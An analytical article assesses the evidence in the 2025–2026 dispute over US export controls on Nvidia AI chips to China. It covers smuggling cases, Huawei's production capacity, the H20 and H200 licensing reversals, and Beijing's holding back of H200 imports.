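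American prosecutors soon produced evidence of smuggling. In November 2025 they charged four people over a scheme that had sent 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips to China. On 8 December the Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. One company and its owner had already pleaded guilty. CNAS estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody counts smuggled goods. Even 10,000 chips would be enough for almost five clusters the size of the one that trained DeepSeek's V3.

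Anthropic was right about smuggling, although its most memorable examples were wrong. The real smuggling cases also support its claim that Chinese buyers are short of good chips, because people do not usually risk prison to supply something that customers can easily get at home.

### Were Chinese developers short of chips, and could Huawei supply them?

Anthropic's best evidence that the chip bans were working was a complaint about them from Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, who had no obvious reason to flatter American policy. But Anthropic's post made too much of another of his remarks, that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power for the same results, by presenting this as an effect of the restrictions. Liang was talking in 2024 about less efficient training methods and data. That inefficiency makes a chip shortage worse, but the shortage did not cause it, and DeepSeek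 removed much of it with V3.

Anthropic also cited Epoch AI's measurement that, since late 2021, American laboratories had increased the compute used to train their models about fivefold a year, and Chinese laboratories about threefold. At those rates, the ratio of American to Chinese training compute grows by about two-thirds every year. Anthropic took this as a sign that the controls were working. But the first controls came in October 2022, about a year after the Chinese slowdown began, so they could not have started it, though they may well have prolonged it.

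Anthropic compared how much computing Huawei's and Nvidia's chips do per watt. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's newest at the time, did half as much as Nvidia's GB200. This is a fair test of engineering but less useful for predicting what China can do, because electricity is the input China has most of. Per processor package, the 910C had a little under a third of the GB200's speed. Anthropic also wrote that only 20% of Huawei's 910B chips came out free of defects, a share that had not improved since 2020. The *Financial Times* had reported in February that the defect-free share of Huawei's newest chips had doubled to nearly 40% in a year.

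Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. That is about 15% of the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had ordered early in the year, by Anthropic's account. If all of Huawei's chips were 910Cs, they would do about 80% as many calculations as the H20s, because each 910C is roughly five times as fast as an H20. But they would move only about an eighth as much data to and from memory.

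Kessler's estimate weakens Nvidia's case about foreign markets, because Huawei had no large surplus to export and countries that could not get Nvidia's chips would have struggled to get Huawei's. It helps Nvidia's case about China, where Huawei was already a serious substitute for the H20 as a source of raw computing power, though a much weaker one for running models. Other analysts thought Huawei could make several times as many chips as Kessler said, which would strengthen Nvidia's case about both China and foreign markets.

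That May, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project using 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. Sacks took this as an example of Huawei's expansion and wrote that the full Chinese technology stack had arrived. The deputy minister's office retracted her remarks the next day, and 3,000 chips would have been a small order.

Nvidia's main evidence was its own market share in China, which Huang said in May had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. This is decent evidence that restrictions send Chinese customers to Chinese suppliers. It does not show that China ended up with more computing power, since Chinese suppliers could take half of a market that had shrunk for lack of chips. It is also weak evidence about the rest of the world, where Nvidia was still selling everything it could make.

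Nvidia also told reporters that China had half of the world's AI researchers. The think tank MacroPolo had found that, of the leading AI researchers in 2022, 47% had earned their first degree in China but only 28% worked there. Nvidia's figure is close to the share who studied in China, but much too high as an estimate of the share who worked there.

### From the July reversal to the H200

On 14 July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to license the H20 after all. Fortune (2025) reports that Huang repeated the news on Chinese state television. He had lobbied for months and met Trump a few days earlier. Transformer reports that Nvidia had also given $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, but so had several companies that did not get what they wanted on chips.

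Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology, which is Sacks's argument in blunter words. He also said the H20 was part of a trade deal over Chinese rare earth magnets, a reason that has nothing to do with who wins in AI. In August, Trump added a condition that Nvidia give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. The payment would not make a dangerous sale safe, and it was an odd tax to put on sales that were supposed to help America win.

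On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a hidden means of tracking or control, and referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In the quarter to October 2025 Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s, roughly 1% of what it had sold in the quarter when the restriction began.

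Senator Tom Cotton introduced the tracking proposal, the Chip Security Act, in May. It would require advanced chips to have a way to confirm which country they were in. This would directly address the smuggling that Anthropic had described, but Nvidia opposed any government-ordered control built into its chips, saying that customers would stop trusting them. The July summons suggests that this worry was reasonable. In December, Nvidia said it had built location software, but customers could choose whether to use it, so it would do little to stop those who were smuggling chips.

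Another bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chip companies offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October. Anthropic supported it, and so, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, did Amazon and Microsoft, which buy large numbers of chips and would have gained priority over Chinese buyers. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve others, and Huang lobbied against the bill in Washington. Congress left it out of the final defence act. The case for the bill was simpler than the wider case for controls. If factories are already making all the AI chips they can, a chip sold to China is one that an American company does not get, regardless of how good Huawei's chips are.

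On 5 November, Huang told the *Financial Times* that "China is going to win the AI race". He blamed regulation by American states and said energy subsidies made power almost free in China. Hours later, Nvidia published a softer statement in which he said China was "nanoseconds behind" and that America had to win over the world's developers. He offered no measurement to support either statement, and most estimates at the time put Chinese models several months behind.

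His point about energy also fits poorly with his policy. If Chinese data centres have plenty of cheap power, chips are the main thing they lack, and selling them chips would help China win. Anthropic could have used the same point to argue against the sales.

On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the government. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. The announcement still went well beyond the July decision, because the H200 does calculations more than six times as fast as the H20 and is faster than Huawei's 910C. The same day, the Justice Department announced the $160 million smuggling case, in which a federal prosecutor called these chips "the building blocks of AI superiority". The department was describing H200 sales to China as a threat to American leadership within hours of Trump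 presenting them as a way to preserve it.

The administration put the decision into effect in January 2026. It agreed to consider licences case by case, subject to security conditions, and limited Chinese buyers to half as many chips as Nvidia sold to American buyers. The government collected its share through a 25% tariff, charged when the chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan, where they were made, to China. Dario Amodei compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. His comparison assumes the claim about the stakes that it is meant to support, because the H200 is comparable to a nuclear weapon only if a modest gain in computing power could bring China lasting dominance.

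### What happened when China could buy

The two cases make different predictions, and 2026 has tested some of them:

| Question | Case for restricting | Case for selling | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will China buy good American chips if it can? | Yes, and it will use them to catch up | Yes, and it will depend less on Huawei | Companies wanted them, but Beijing held most back |
| What limits Huawei's output? | Factories and memory | Customers | Mainly memory, in Epoch AI's estimate |
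| What happens to Chinese models without many new Nvidia chips? | They fall further behind | Huawei fills the gap | They are still about eight or nine months behind |

Washington approved ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that the first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent after Beijing relaxed its block, but most had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electrical power to run them. By early November, about 600,000 chips were held there because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

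On 17 November, Colette Kress, who had just replaced Huang as interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter, so the Chinese sales were about 2% of the total and the company could easily do without them by then.

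The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with those sales. At $23,500 each, 600,000 chips would cost about $14 billion, nearly six times Nvidia's sales to China in the quarter. Nvidia may have sold many of them earlier or not yet been paid, or the sources may have overestimated the number.

If the figure is right, the H200s that Beijing was holding back in Hong Kong would have roughly matched the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, and Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei's output for the year will equal roughly 540,000 to 750,000 H100s.

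This weakens the argument that sales keep China dependent on American technology. The United States offered a better chip than Huawei's and Chinese companies wanted it, but the Chinese government kept most of it out because it wanted to rely less on American suppliers. Nvidia's defenders can answer that three years of controls taught Beijing to distrust those suppliers, and that it would gladly have kept buying if Washington had never cut it off. That may be true, but it is an argument against the decisions of 2022. Permission to buy the H200 did not remove the distrust that existed by 2026.

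The events are also hard to explain for supporters of controls, who expected China to take every chip it could get. Many of them described a race that a few months might decide, but a government that believed it was in such a race would hardly leave 600,000 chips in storage. Beijing may have thought that Huawei's growth over the next decade mattered more than extra computing power now, or that companies could rent enough chips abroad in the meantime.

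The steady lag in Chinese models does not settle the matter either, because nobody knows how much of their computing power came from Huawei chips and how much from rented or smuggled Nvidia chips.

Chinese developers have made some progress with Huawei's chips. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on them, failed despite help from Huawei's engineers, and gone back to Nvidia for training while using Huawei's chips to run the model. In January 2026 Zhipu said it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware. Running a model is less demanding than training one, and an image generator needs far less computing power than a frontier language model. If Chinese companies come to train their best language models on Huawei's chips and stay within a year of American ones, the controls will have lost most of their effect.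 A lag that grows once smuggled and rented chips are hard to get would suggest that the controls are working.
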